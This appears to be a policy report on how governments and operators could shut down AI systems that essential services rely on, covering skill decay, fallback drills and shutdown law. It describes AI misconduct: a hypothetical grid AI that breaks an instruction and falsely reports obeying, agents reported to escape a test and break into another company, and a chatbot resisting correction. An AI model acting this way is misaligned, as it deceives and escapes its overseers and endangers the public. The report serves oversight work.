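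Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of unaided colonoscopies (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

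However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies after AI arrived, compared with 795 before, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Others doubted that three months was long enough for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill.

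Another figure from the study supports the critics. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. If it helped in Poland too, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been under more pressure. Either would explain part of the fall in unaided detection without any loss of skill.

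If the whole fall was a loss of skill, though, switching the AI off would lower the centres' detection rate by about 3 points and leave it 6 points lower than if they had never adopted AI. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and then compare everyone's unaided performance. Until somebody does that, the 6-point figure is better treated as a warning that AI may erode skill than as an estimate of how much.

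Airlines have a longer record, since pilots have relied on autopilots for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away automation. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though many rarely practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

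Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found more loss of hand control. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, generally flew the approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The two results are compatible if hand control fades slowly and only with very little use, while the thinking behind it fades sooner. If so, ambulance dispatchers could still work the radio but might lose their sense of where every ambulance was and which district was about to run short.

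Failing to acquire a skill is a separate problem from losing one, and researchers have studied it in experiments. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a later test without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. Among the AI users, those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code.

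In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar among nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students. Students with a ChatGPT-style assistant did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse once the researchers took it away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Both experiments were short, and neither involved emergency work. But they suggest that an operator could lose the ability to work without AI even if its experienced staff forget nothing, as those staff retire and their replacements learn the job with AI from the first day.

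### What a credible test would look like in a chemical plant

An operator can find out whether its staff could take over from an AI by switching it off and watching how they manage. Chemical plants are a good place to work out how to run such a test because they already separate production from safety. Ordinary control software keeps temperatures and pressures close to target values, while an independent safety system closes valves or shuts the unit down if a reading becomes dangerous. AI is usually a layer above both that recommends targets or sorts alarms by importance. In 2022, however, an AI directly controlled a distillation column at a Japanese plant for 35 days.

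Switching the AI off should therefore not cause an explosion, but operators might be unable to hold the unit steady and have to shut it down. That would be serious if the plant made, say, chlorine for drinking water during an epidemic.

Suppose the plant wants to test whether it could run for 72 hours without AI. Managers would first write down what counts as success, such as a stable unit within 30 minutes and product that meets its specification for the rest of the test. They would then choose a date without telling the shift. On that date they would turn off everything that depends on AI, including the alarm sorting and the summary screens, because operators may rely on those more than on the recommended targets. They would leave the safety system on.

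The test would use the ordinary rota, including the newest operator and the night shift. If managers bring in their most experienced engineer for the day, they learn only what that engineer can do. Three days is long enough to include several shift changes, when a tired crew has to explain an unfamiliar situation to the next one. Observers would record how long the unit took to settle, which alarms people missed, how much product they discarded and whether the safety system activated. Any supervisor could end the test at once, and managers would have to treat that as a useful result, since a crew that expects blame will carry on for too long.

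Few plants would agree to a full live test at first. *SoK* lists continuous operation and limited testing windows among the constraints on critical infrastructure. A plant could run the 72-hour test on a simulator, then run the real unit for a few hours when demand is low. It should then repeat the test with a third of the crew missing, because a fallback that works only with full staffing may fail in a pandemic. The share of normal output that the crew achieves directly measures how well the fallback works, and the plant can compare it with the break-even level *f\** in the earlier grid model.

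A single pass would not stay valid for long. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from dozens of studies. They found little loss of skill immediately after training but a very large loss after more than a year without practice, and the loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. American safety rules require refresher training for operators of hazardous chemical processes at least every three years. On this evidence, three years may be much too long for a skill that the AI has taken over completely.

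After the test, the AI could return first as an adviser while the crew kept running the unit. Comparing its recommendations with the crew's decisions for a week or two would show where the crew had struggled, and sometimes where the AI was wrong.

### An outage ends

Even a three-day test differs from decommissioning because everyone knows the AI is coming back. Hospitals can postpone routine operations for a day, technicians can work through the night, and students can leave an assignment until Monday, but none of these measures works for a year. A service that gets through an outage by postponing work has not shown that it can do the work without the AI.

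Outages can also make decommissioning look harder than it is. They come without notice, while an operator that plans a shutdown can hire and train people first, simplify the work, and warn everyone who depends on the system. The first day of an outage is therefore probably worse than the first day of a planned shutdown. It is also a poor guide to how staff would manage months later, since they may recover neglected skills by using them every day.

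The longest cases come closest to answering that, but their outcomes differed. Ukraine's electricity companies kept the power on for months with impaired control rooms, while the hospital attacks caused harm within weeks, including to patients elsewhere. People had not been using AI in either case. An operator that wants to decommission a critical AI system could get better evidence by leaving it off at one site for several months, with the other sites ready to help. It could then publish how much work the staff completed, how many mistakes they made and how many resigned.

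## What existing law says about stopping AI and about emergencies

Few of the laws written for AI let anyone stop a system that is already running, and those that do seldom specify how the stop should work. Emergency exemptions in Europe mostly let officials start using a system before it has passed the normal checks. Some also require an immediate stop if a judge or regulator later refuses permission. By contrast, a waiver for US government agencies can keep a system running that would otherwise have to stop.

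### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez compared forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning that they allow a public authority to order a halt, require a company to carry one out, or require the system to be built so that it can be halted. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labelling AI content.

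The proportion depends heavily on which documents are counted. Twelve of the forty are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which are not binding. Another thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, a subject that doesn't involve power grids or ambulances. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen have a binding stop requirement.

The narrow coverage of the seven laws is more worrying than their small number. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law target a system in operation. The other four act on a service or a licence. The California law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can't label its output.

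None of the seven fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may return to service. One of the Chinese rules partly covers preservation by requiring a company that stops a human-like chatbot because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records. These details matter for an ambulance scheduler because, if the vendor stops the model, crews still have the assignments it has already sent, and dispatchers need to know which calls it had ranked and which it had not reached.

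Perez left out laws that govern a particular industry, such as vehicle codes. That is reasonable in a study of AI law, but the survey therefore understates what governments can stop. Regulators have already intervened without needing an AI law. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2021 California's motor vehicle department suspended the permit that let the company Pony.ai test driverless cars.

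### Who stops harmful AI

Perez's study of recorded incidents, which found no stop in about 80% of cases, also shows who stops AI systems when somebody does. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each read the reports on the other 1,400 separately and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. He settled disagreements between the models himself or by rules fixed in advance.

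In the remaining 1,213 incidents, Perez counted 241 stops. Companies and other private institutions made 76 of them, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the technical means were missing in 126. Missing technical means were more common than missing authority in incidents involving physical harms (51 to 13) and AI agents acting with little supervision (30 to 5).

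The coding is more reliable on what stopped a system than on whether a stop was feasible. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed on the first question in about 80% of incidents and on the second in only 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so the two models can make the same mistake. Because those cases were chosen mainly for their difficulty, they don't give an error rate for the whole study.

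The count of 506 legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule, which treated harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those 331, there would be 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones. Missing authority would still be the more common problem, but its share would fall from 80% to 58%.

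The study also gives weak evidence about what authorities do when an essential service depends on AI, though it is good evidence that built-in switches seldom end AI harms. Many of its incidents were over before anyone could intervene. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. The study does not test whether an emergency or people's reliance on a system kept it running.

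### A stop button that no authority may press

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The button is for the person who oversees the system, who answers to the organisation using it, and no public authority may press it. The organisation must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it according to its instructions could still create a serious risk.

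The Act does not define a safe state, as Perez points out. For an ambulance scheduler, a safe state might be a printed list of open calls and the last known position of every ambulance. A blank screen would probably not be one.

Public authorities have powers over the market instead. If a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, the authority can make the supplier correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the supplier doesn't comply, the authority must act itself. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so this power can apply to a running service. But 15 working days is three weeks, a long time for a scheduler to keep under-ranking calls from people with strong accents. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission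 can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave some of these powers to the Commission's AI Office. The Office now supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but national authorities still supervise safety components in electricity, water and other critical infrastructure. The Office could therefore recall an ambulance scheduler sold by the company that trained its model, while a national authority would be responsible for one built on another company's model. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office may take up to four months to say whether it will act.

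The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are the rules that matter most here. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), days before those duties were due to begin. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late.

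*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the stop-button requirement and the duty to suspend. Authorities have had their market powers since August 2026, but they can hardly find that a supplier has broken duties that have not yet taken effect. Until December 2027, a European regulator worried about an ambulance scheduler would probably have to use another law, as Italy's data-protection authority did with ChatGPT.

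Systems bought before then may be exempt for longer. As passed in 2024, the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under those terms, a city that bought a scheduler during an emergency in 2027 could run it for about three years without the stop button that a newer one would need.

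Reliance on a system might also change which rules apply to it. The 2026 amendment treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it only improves efficiency. A grid scheduler bought to save money could therefore become a safety component as engineers lose the ability to work without it. However, the amendment's preamble ties the classification to the supplier's intended purpose, so a supplier could argue that its customers' dependence doesn't affect it.

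### Requests in Korea and suspension in Vietnam

Korean law comes closest to letting a public authority shut down an AI system. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate "emergency shutdown". The request must be necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

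Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution organises its use. In addition, the science ministry can only recommend that companies prepare for emergency shutdown. An agency could therefore ask for a shutdown that the operator has no quick way to carry out.

The "good cause" exception might matter even more for a critical system. An ambulance service that no longer has trained dispatchers could argue that stopping the scheduler would kill more people than leaving it on. It might be right, but the law does not settle whether a danger the operator created by neglecting its fallback counts as good cause.

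Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds little. It lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Its only reference to the older shutdown power is a provision to fund research into how that power might work.

Under Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can require a suspension or recall when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national instrument he surveyed.

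Vietnam also deals with older systems more carefully than the EU does. These systems have 12 months to comply with the new law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state can suspend or end the operation of any system that it finds poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

### What an emergency suspends in Europe

The broadest European exemption applies even without an emergency. The AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This reflects the EU's limited role in defence, and national law and the laws of war still apply. If an army took over a city's ambulance scheduler and used it only to evacuate soldiers, the Act's stop provisions would no longer cover it. The Act would still apply if the scheduler also sent ambulances to civilians.

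Article 46 of the AI Act is the main emergency exemption for civilian systems. It lets an authority allow a high-risk system into use "for exceptional reasons of public security" or to protect life, health or key infrastructure, among other grounds (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). Permission lasts for "a limited period" while the supplier completes the normal conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

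The exemption relaxes the procedure but not the requirements, and the authority may grant it only after concluding that the system meets those requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, including emergency dispatch, the supplier normally carries out the assessment itself. An emergency request could therefore bring in a regulator who would otherwise not have examined the system before it went into use. The weakness is that the regulator has to reach a conclusion before the supplier has produced all the evidence.

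The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about the permission, and they have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. The Act doesn't limit how long a temporary permission can last, so a slow assessment could keep one in force for a long time.

When there is an urgent threat, police and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system without permission, provided they ask for it during or after the use "without undue delay". If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

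Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems* places article 46 in section 5, outside the sections that the 2026 amendment postponed. The exemption therefore appears to have applied since August 2026, although most of the duties it relaxes will not apply until December 2027 or later.

AI in certain regulated products follows separate rules. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (Eurlexa, 2024) created emergency assessment procedures for products such as protective equipment and gas appliances. These procedures have applied since 29 May 2026 and depend on an "internal market emergency", so a formal emergency does change which checks these products must pass.

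The strictest rule bans the police from using live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places. The Act makes exceptions for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack, but only where national law allows them. Even then, the police normally need permission beforehand from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. This part of the Act has applied since February 2025.

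Suppose the police start scanning a railway station at 6 p.m. on Monday after a credible bomb threat. They must apply to a judge by 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The Act sets no deadline for the judge's answer, so the system could run for longer if the court is slow. But a refusal on Wednesday would come before the police had reorganised their work around the system.

### American waivers

The United States has no general law for stopping an AI system, although the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create one. It does have a rule for the government's own systems, but that rule is not among Perez's forty instruments. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave civilian agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights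 or safety. The standards include testing before use, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact system that does not meet them.

However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive one or more of the standards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that applying the standard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary, but the waiver has no fixed end date.

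The second ground makes dependence on an AI system a legal reason to keep using it, so an agency that has let its staff's skills lapse has a stronger case for a waiver than one whose staff have stayed in practice. The Pentagon's exemption for Claude had the same weakness.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, requires certain autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the separate legal review. The directive covers weapons, so it would not normally apply to software that summarises intelligence for people to act on.

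| Exemption | Who grants it | How long it lasts | Who reviews it | Does refusal force a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU military exclusion | Nobody, because it is automatic | While the use is exclusively military | Nobody under the Act | Not applicable |
| EU article 46, request in advance | National authority | Limited period, no maximum | Commission and other member states | The system may not start |
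| EU article 46, urgent use | National authority, after use begins | Limited period, no maximum | Commission and other member states | Yes, immediately |
| EU urgent biometric identification | Judge or independent authority | Only as long as strictly necessary | Data-protection and market authorities receive notice | Yes, and police must delete the data |
| US civilian agency waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | No fixed end | Budget office receives a report | Yes, unless the system meets the standards |
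| Pentagon weapons waiver | Deputy defence secretary | No fixed end | Department's lawyers, on legality only | The weapon must pass the normal review |

The biometric rule is the strongest of these because someone outside the police makes the decision, and makes it early, when stopping would cause little disruption. The American civilian waiver is weaker on both points because an agency official decides whether the agency may continue, perhaps after years of use. The budget office learns of the waiver, but the memorandum does not require its approval.

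Approval after the fact would work less well for an ambulance scheduler than for a police search. A search ends when the police find the person, while emergency calls keep coming. If a decision on urgent permission under article 46 took two months, the ambulance service might already depend on the scheduler by the time permission was refused.

There is still a good case for exemptions. Suppose a flood cuts off several towns, and a tool that predicts which roads will stay open has performed well in trials but has not finished its assessment. People could die if officials have to wait three months for the paperwork. Without a legal exemption, officials might also use the tool informally, without telling anyone and with no duty to stop. South Africa's use of a looser disaster law during Covid-19 suggests that very strict rules can lead officials to avoid them.

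A temporary permission could become the normal way to run the system. This happened at the Campbell coal plant, even though its 90-day orders had a clearer time limit than any exemption in the table.

### What officials do with these powers

A legal text sets out officials' powers but doesn't show which ones they will use. When the US government wanted to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an export-control order, which no survey of AI laws would have predicted. It had issued an executive order on AI security a week earlier, but Perez notes that none of the officials named in that order was involved. Similarly, a government that wants a supplier to continue may use the Defense Production Act without needing an exemption from an AI law.

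Officials may also leave a power unused. In 340 of Perez's incidents, nobody stopped the system even though somebody could have. Korea's shutdown power has been law since 2020, but we can't tell from its wording whether a minister would use it on a system that hospitals needed that night.

Records of actual waivers would be better evidence, but it is unclear how many the American civilian agencies or the Pentagon have granted. Even an exact count for the civilian agencies would be hard to interpret, because an agency avoids the standards if it decides that its AI is not high-impact. An agency with no waivers might have met every standard, or it might have decided that the dispatcher, not the software, was the principal basis for each decision.

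## Proposals for shutdown authority that survives a crisis

Legislators in Washington, London and Sacramento have proposed new powers to shut down AI systems, since existing law provides so few. Researchers have suggested ways to make a shutdown less disruptive or more automatic, such as permissions that expire and a duty to keep essential services going without AI. None of these proposals has become law. They would be hardest to rely on in a war, because the officials who could order a shutdown may be the ones who most want to keep the system on.

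### A faulty grid AI in wartime

Suppose a country at war uses an AI system to balance its national grid. Every few seconds, the system adjusts how much electricity power stations and batteries supply to match demand. A specialist company built the system on a frontier model, which a large developer runs in a commercial data centre.

One night the grid's engineers discover that the AI has twice overloaded a damaged transmission line they had told it to protect, and falsely recorded that it had obeyed. If the line fails, part of the capital could lose power. But the enemy is bombing substations every few days, and the AI reroutes electricity around the damage faster than people can. The same grid supplies hospitals, army bases and arms factories.

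Someone must have the authority to order a shutdown and be willing to use it. A member of the government fighting the war is less likely to be willing. The authority is also less effective if officials can waive it or if it doesn't cover military users. A shutdown plan also has to account for hospitals and water pumps, which will still need electricity once the AI is off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

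In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill's introduction, covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review both definitions every year.

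These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

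One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other three require no deaths or damage. They are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing don't count.

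A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and the request is considered refused if no answer comes. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving it. After a hearing, a company that disobeyed the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Other breaches could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. A developer earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the larger fine for some time.

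*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent events, but the bill might not have covered either. The first was the danger that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a user who gets around a model's safeguards has not clearly made it pursue a goal of its own. In the second, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have argued that this happened during structured testing, though that argument weakens once the agents have left the test environment.

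The grid fault would probably qualify, because the AI disobeyed an instruction about critical infrastructure and then hid that it had. The order would go to the model's developer, since the grid operator doesn't sell AI and the specialist company may earn too little from it. The Secretary could tell the developer to suspend only the grid's account, without cutting off its other customers. But if the specialist company had trained a small model for $5 million, the Act would not apply, however much the country depended on the model.

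The Secretary and both officials to be consulted serve the president, who also commands the armed forces. The bill has no waiver, but a president who wanted the AI to stay on would not need one, because the Secretary "may" order a shutdown and nobody can require it. The government could also keep the AI running under other laws, such as the Defense Production Act, which might compel the developer to keep supplying the model. The bill has no rule on whether such an order or a shutdown order would prevail.

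The bill does not mention military users, so an order to end all access would include them, but the Secretary could write a narrower one. Even under an order to end all access, the developer might be unable to reach a model installed on a closed military network, as was the case with Claude.

The bill does even less to keep essential services running during a shutdown. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring a graduated response, which could include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could still decide not to require any backup. Any such requirement would also fall on the developer, which can't train a grid operator's engineers.

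An earlier bill, California's S.B. 1047 of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and any versions they controlled. Developers would also have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This duty was more direct than the one in the federal bill, but it left the decision to the developer, which may know very little about a customer's grid.

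Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 that September. He objected in part that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The federal bill has the same weakness, as the $5 million grid model shows.

### Where to cut the connection

Perez identifies at least six points where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, the interfaces through which the agent acts on other systems, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these points, and stopping the agent at one may leave it active at another.

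In the grid example, if the developer stops the model, power stations may still follow the last instructions they received while demand changes. Cutting power to the data centre may erase the records engineers need to find the fault. The best place to intervene is probably the interface between the AI and the power stations. Engineers could block new instructions there, hand control to older software, and study the AI while it runs without affecting the grid.

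The grid operator controls that interface, so it could act without a minister's order or the developer's help. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to favour controls close to where harm occurs. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

Perez would require everyone who controls one of these places to maintain the ability to stop the system there, and to agree on a joint plan before the system goes into service. A public agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and others to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Unlike the Secretary under the federal bill, the agency could act before an incident occurred.

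The case for a binding plan comes partly from the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers contained it through voluntary cooperation. One participant recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left. Such an arrangement may be too fragile for a grid in wartime, when one company could be in a neutral country and another could have contracts with the army.

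Perez also proposes that physical equipment run by AI have a manual control that anyone present could use to begin a safe stop. On a national grid, this switch would have to be in a guarded control room and hand operation over to the older software instead of cutting the power. But people may not use a stop button even when there is one. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The grid's engineers would need explicit instructions to disconnect the AI when it breaks a safety limit, and protection from punishment if they are wrong.

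### Britain's last-resort powers

British legislators have tried to add a broader power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors from several parties proposed a clause titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). The Commons passed the Bill in June without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, an independent member, then proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

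Both versions would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, so the minister could shut down the grid AI before a blackout. But the shutdown could also cause such disruption, and neither version explains how to compare the two risks.

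The minister would have to report the direction and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Operators would have to maintain shutdown equipment and secure channels for receiving the order, and hold regular exercises. They could not resume operations until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. In the Lords version, an operator or AI provider that failed to meet these requirements could face criminal charges, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

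This has stronger provisions for preparation and the return to service than the American bill. But the exercises would test whether a data centre could receive and carry out the order, not whether the grid could run afterwards. A member of the cabinet running the war would also make the decision, and a government that disliked the idea could never make the regulations.

Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, but ministers rejected them in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report, gives their reason: blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. That objection is fair when the threat is an attack from abroad, but it doesn't apply to the grid example,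 where the danger comes from an AI's connection to British power stations and ends when the engineers cut that connection.

The government chose to focus on understanding and responding to incidents. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement of 12 October, that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government was also considering how the Bill could deal with loss-of-control risks, for example through reports of near misses. A week later, it put forward an amendment that would help it investigate AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with further regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

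Near-miss reports could have revealed the overloaded line before anything failed. The government may be increasing its dependence on AI while it plans for incidents. Narayan also announced an urgent extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to strengthen departments' cyber defences, after pilots found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses. The work sounds valuable, but departments will find it harder to give up the models if their own specialists stop doing this work.

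### Abuse by the people who hold the switch

A serious objection to a shutdown power is that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes or to silence a chatbot. Federal courts have already disagreed over whether the government punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment article on the October amendment, warns that the amendment would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

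The American bill's definitions could be abused. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began adding political claims about South Africa to unrelated answers, and Perez counts this as one of only two recorded incidents in which a system resisted attempts to stop or correct it. The bill defines loss of control as the pursuit of an unintended goal, and an official who disliked a chatbot's politics might apply that definition to such behaviour. Perez notes that stop powers in China's rules already serve mainly to control information.

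Supporters can reply that governments already stop AI without a dedicated law. Unlike the order that removed Fable 5, the bill would at least require specified grounds, a report to Congress and a route to court. This reply would be stronger if the bill prevented the government from using export controls for the same purpose. As drafted, the bill would add a new power while still allowing the government to use export controls this way.

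A narrower law would reduce the danger. Congress could limit compulsory shutdowns to AI that operates equipment or acts on other people's computers, which would cover the grid and leave most chatbot speech alone. But the law would then no longer cover a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon. Sobel's clause includes another useful safeguard, which would let the High Court cancel requirements and order compensation. Compensation could reduce the company's losses from a wrongful shutdown, but the prospect of paying it might also make a minister hesitate when the danger was real.

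In wartime the executive might also use the power only against systems other than its own. Dividing the authority would help. For instance, the grid's duty engineer could disconnect the AI for a day without asking anyone. An independent electricity regulator could extend the disconnection to two weeks, and both the regulator and the operator would have to agree to reconnect it. The government could still ask parliament to overrule them, but it would have to do so openly.

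Giving more people the authority to stop the AI would lead to more mistaken stops. The country could tolerate those if the engineers could run the grid well without the AI. If they couldn't, dividing that authority might be more dangerous than the fault it was meant to contain.

### Attackers who want the AI off

An enemy that can't destroy a country's power stations might try to trigger the shutdown switch instead. Perez therefore argues that stop commands need authentication and a check that the sender has authority to require that particular action. The AI should have no part in either step, since a faulty AI could reject a valid order. The British proposals would require secure channels, also to guard against false commands.

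Authentication deals fairly well with forged orders, but not with genuine orders that officials were tricked into giving. An enemy could feed false readings into the grid so that the AI seemed to be overloading a line, and officials would then order it to stop. Before a long shutdown, engineers should compare the AI's records with independent meters. A brief disconnection should not have to wait for that check, because the fault might be real.

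The enemy could also cut communications so that no order got through, which is another reason to let people in the control room act on their own authority. The best protection, though, is to ensure that switching off the AI leads only to short, planned power cuts, because the enemy would gain much less from those than from a blackout in the capital.

### What happens if nobody renews

Perez's proposed orders would expire after a short period unless the authority renewed them on fresh evidence that they were still necessary. This would prevent an official from keeping a company shut down for years by doing nothing. But a ministry busy with a war might miss the renewal date, and the grid AI could return to service with the same fault. Perez would also have each order set conditions for the return to service and name who may certify that they have been met. The law should keep the AI disconnected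 from the grid until it has that certification, even if the order's other restrictions have expired.

If an AI's permission to run has an expiry date, the AI stops unless someone renews the permission. Australia's COVIDSafe law had no such default and relied on a minister to decide that the app should end. But an expiry date achieves little if one official can keep renewing the permission with the same justification, as with the American coal plants. Renewing the grid AI's permission could require fresh evidence, such as how often it had broken a limit since the last renewal, how well the engineers had managed without it in their latest drill, and what they still needed before they could replace it.

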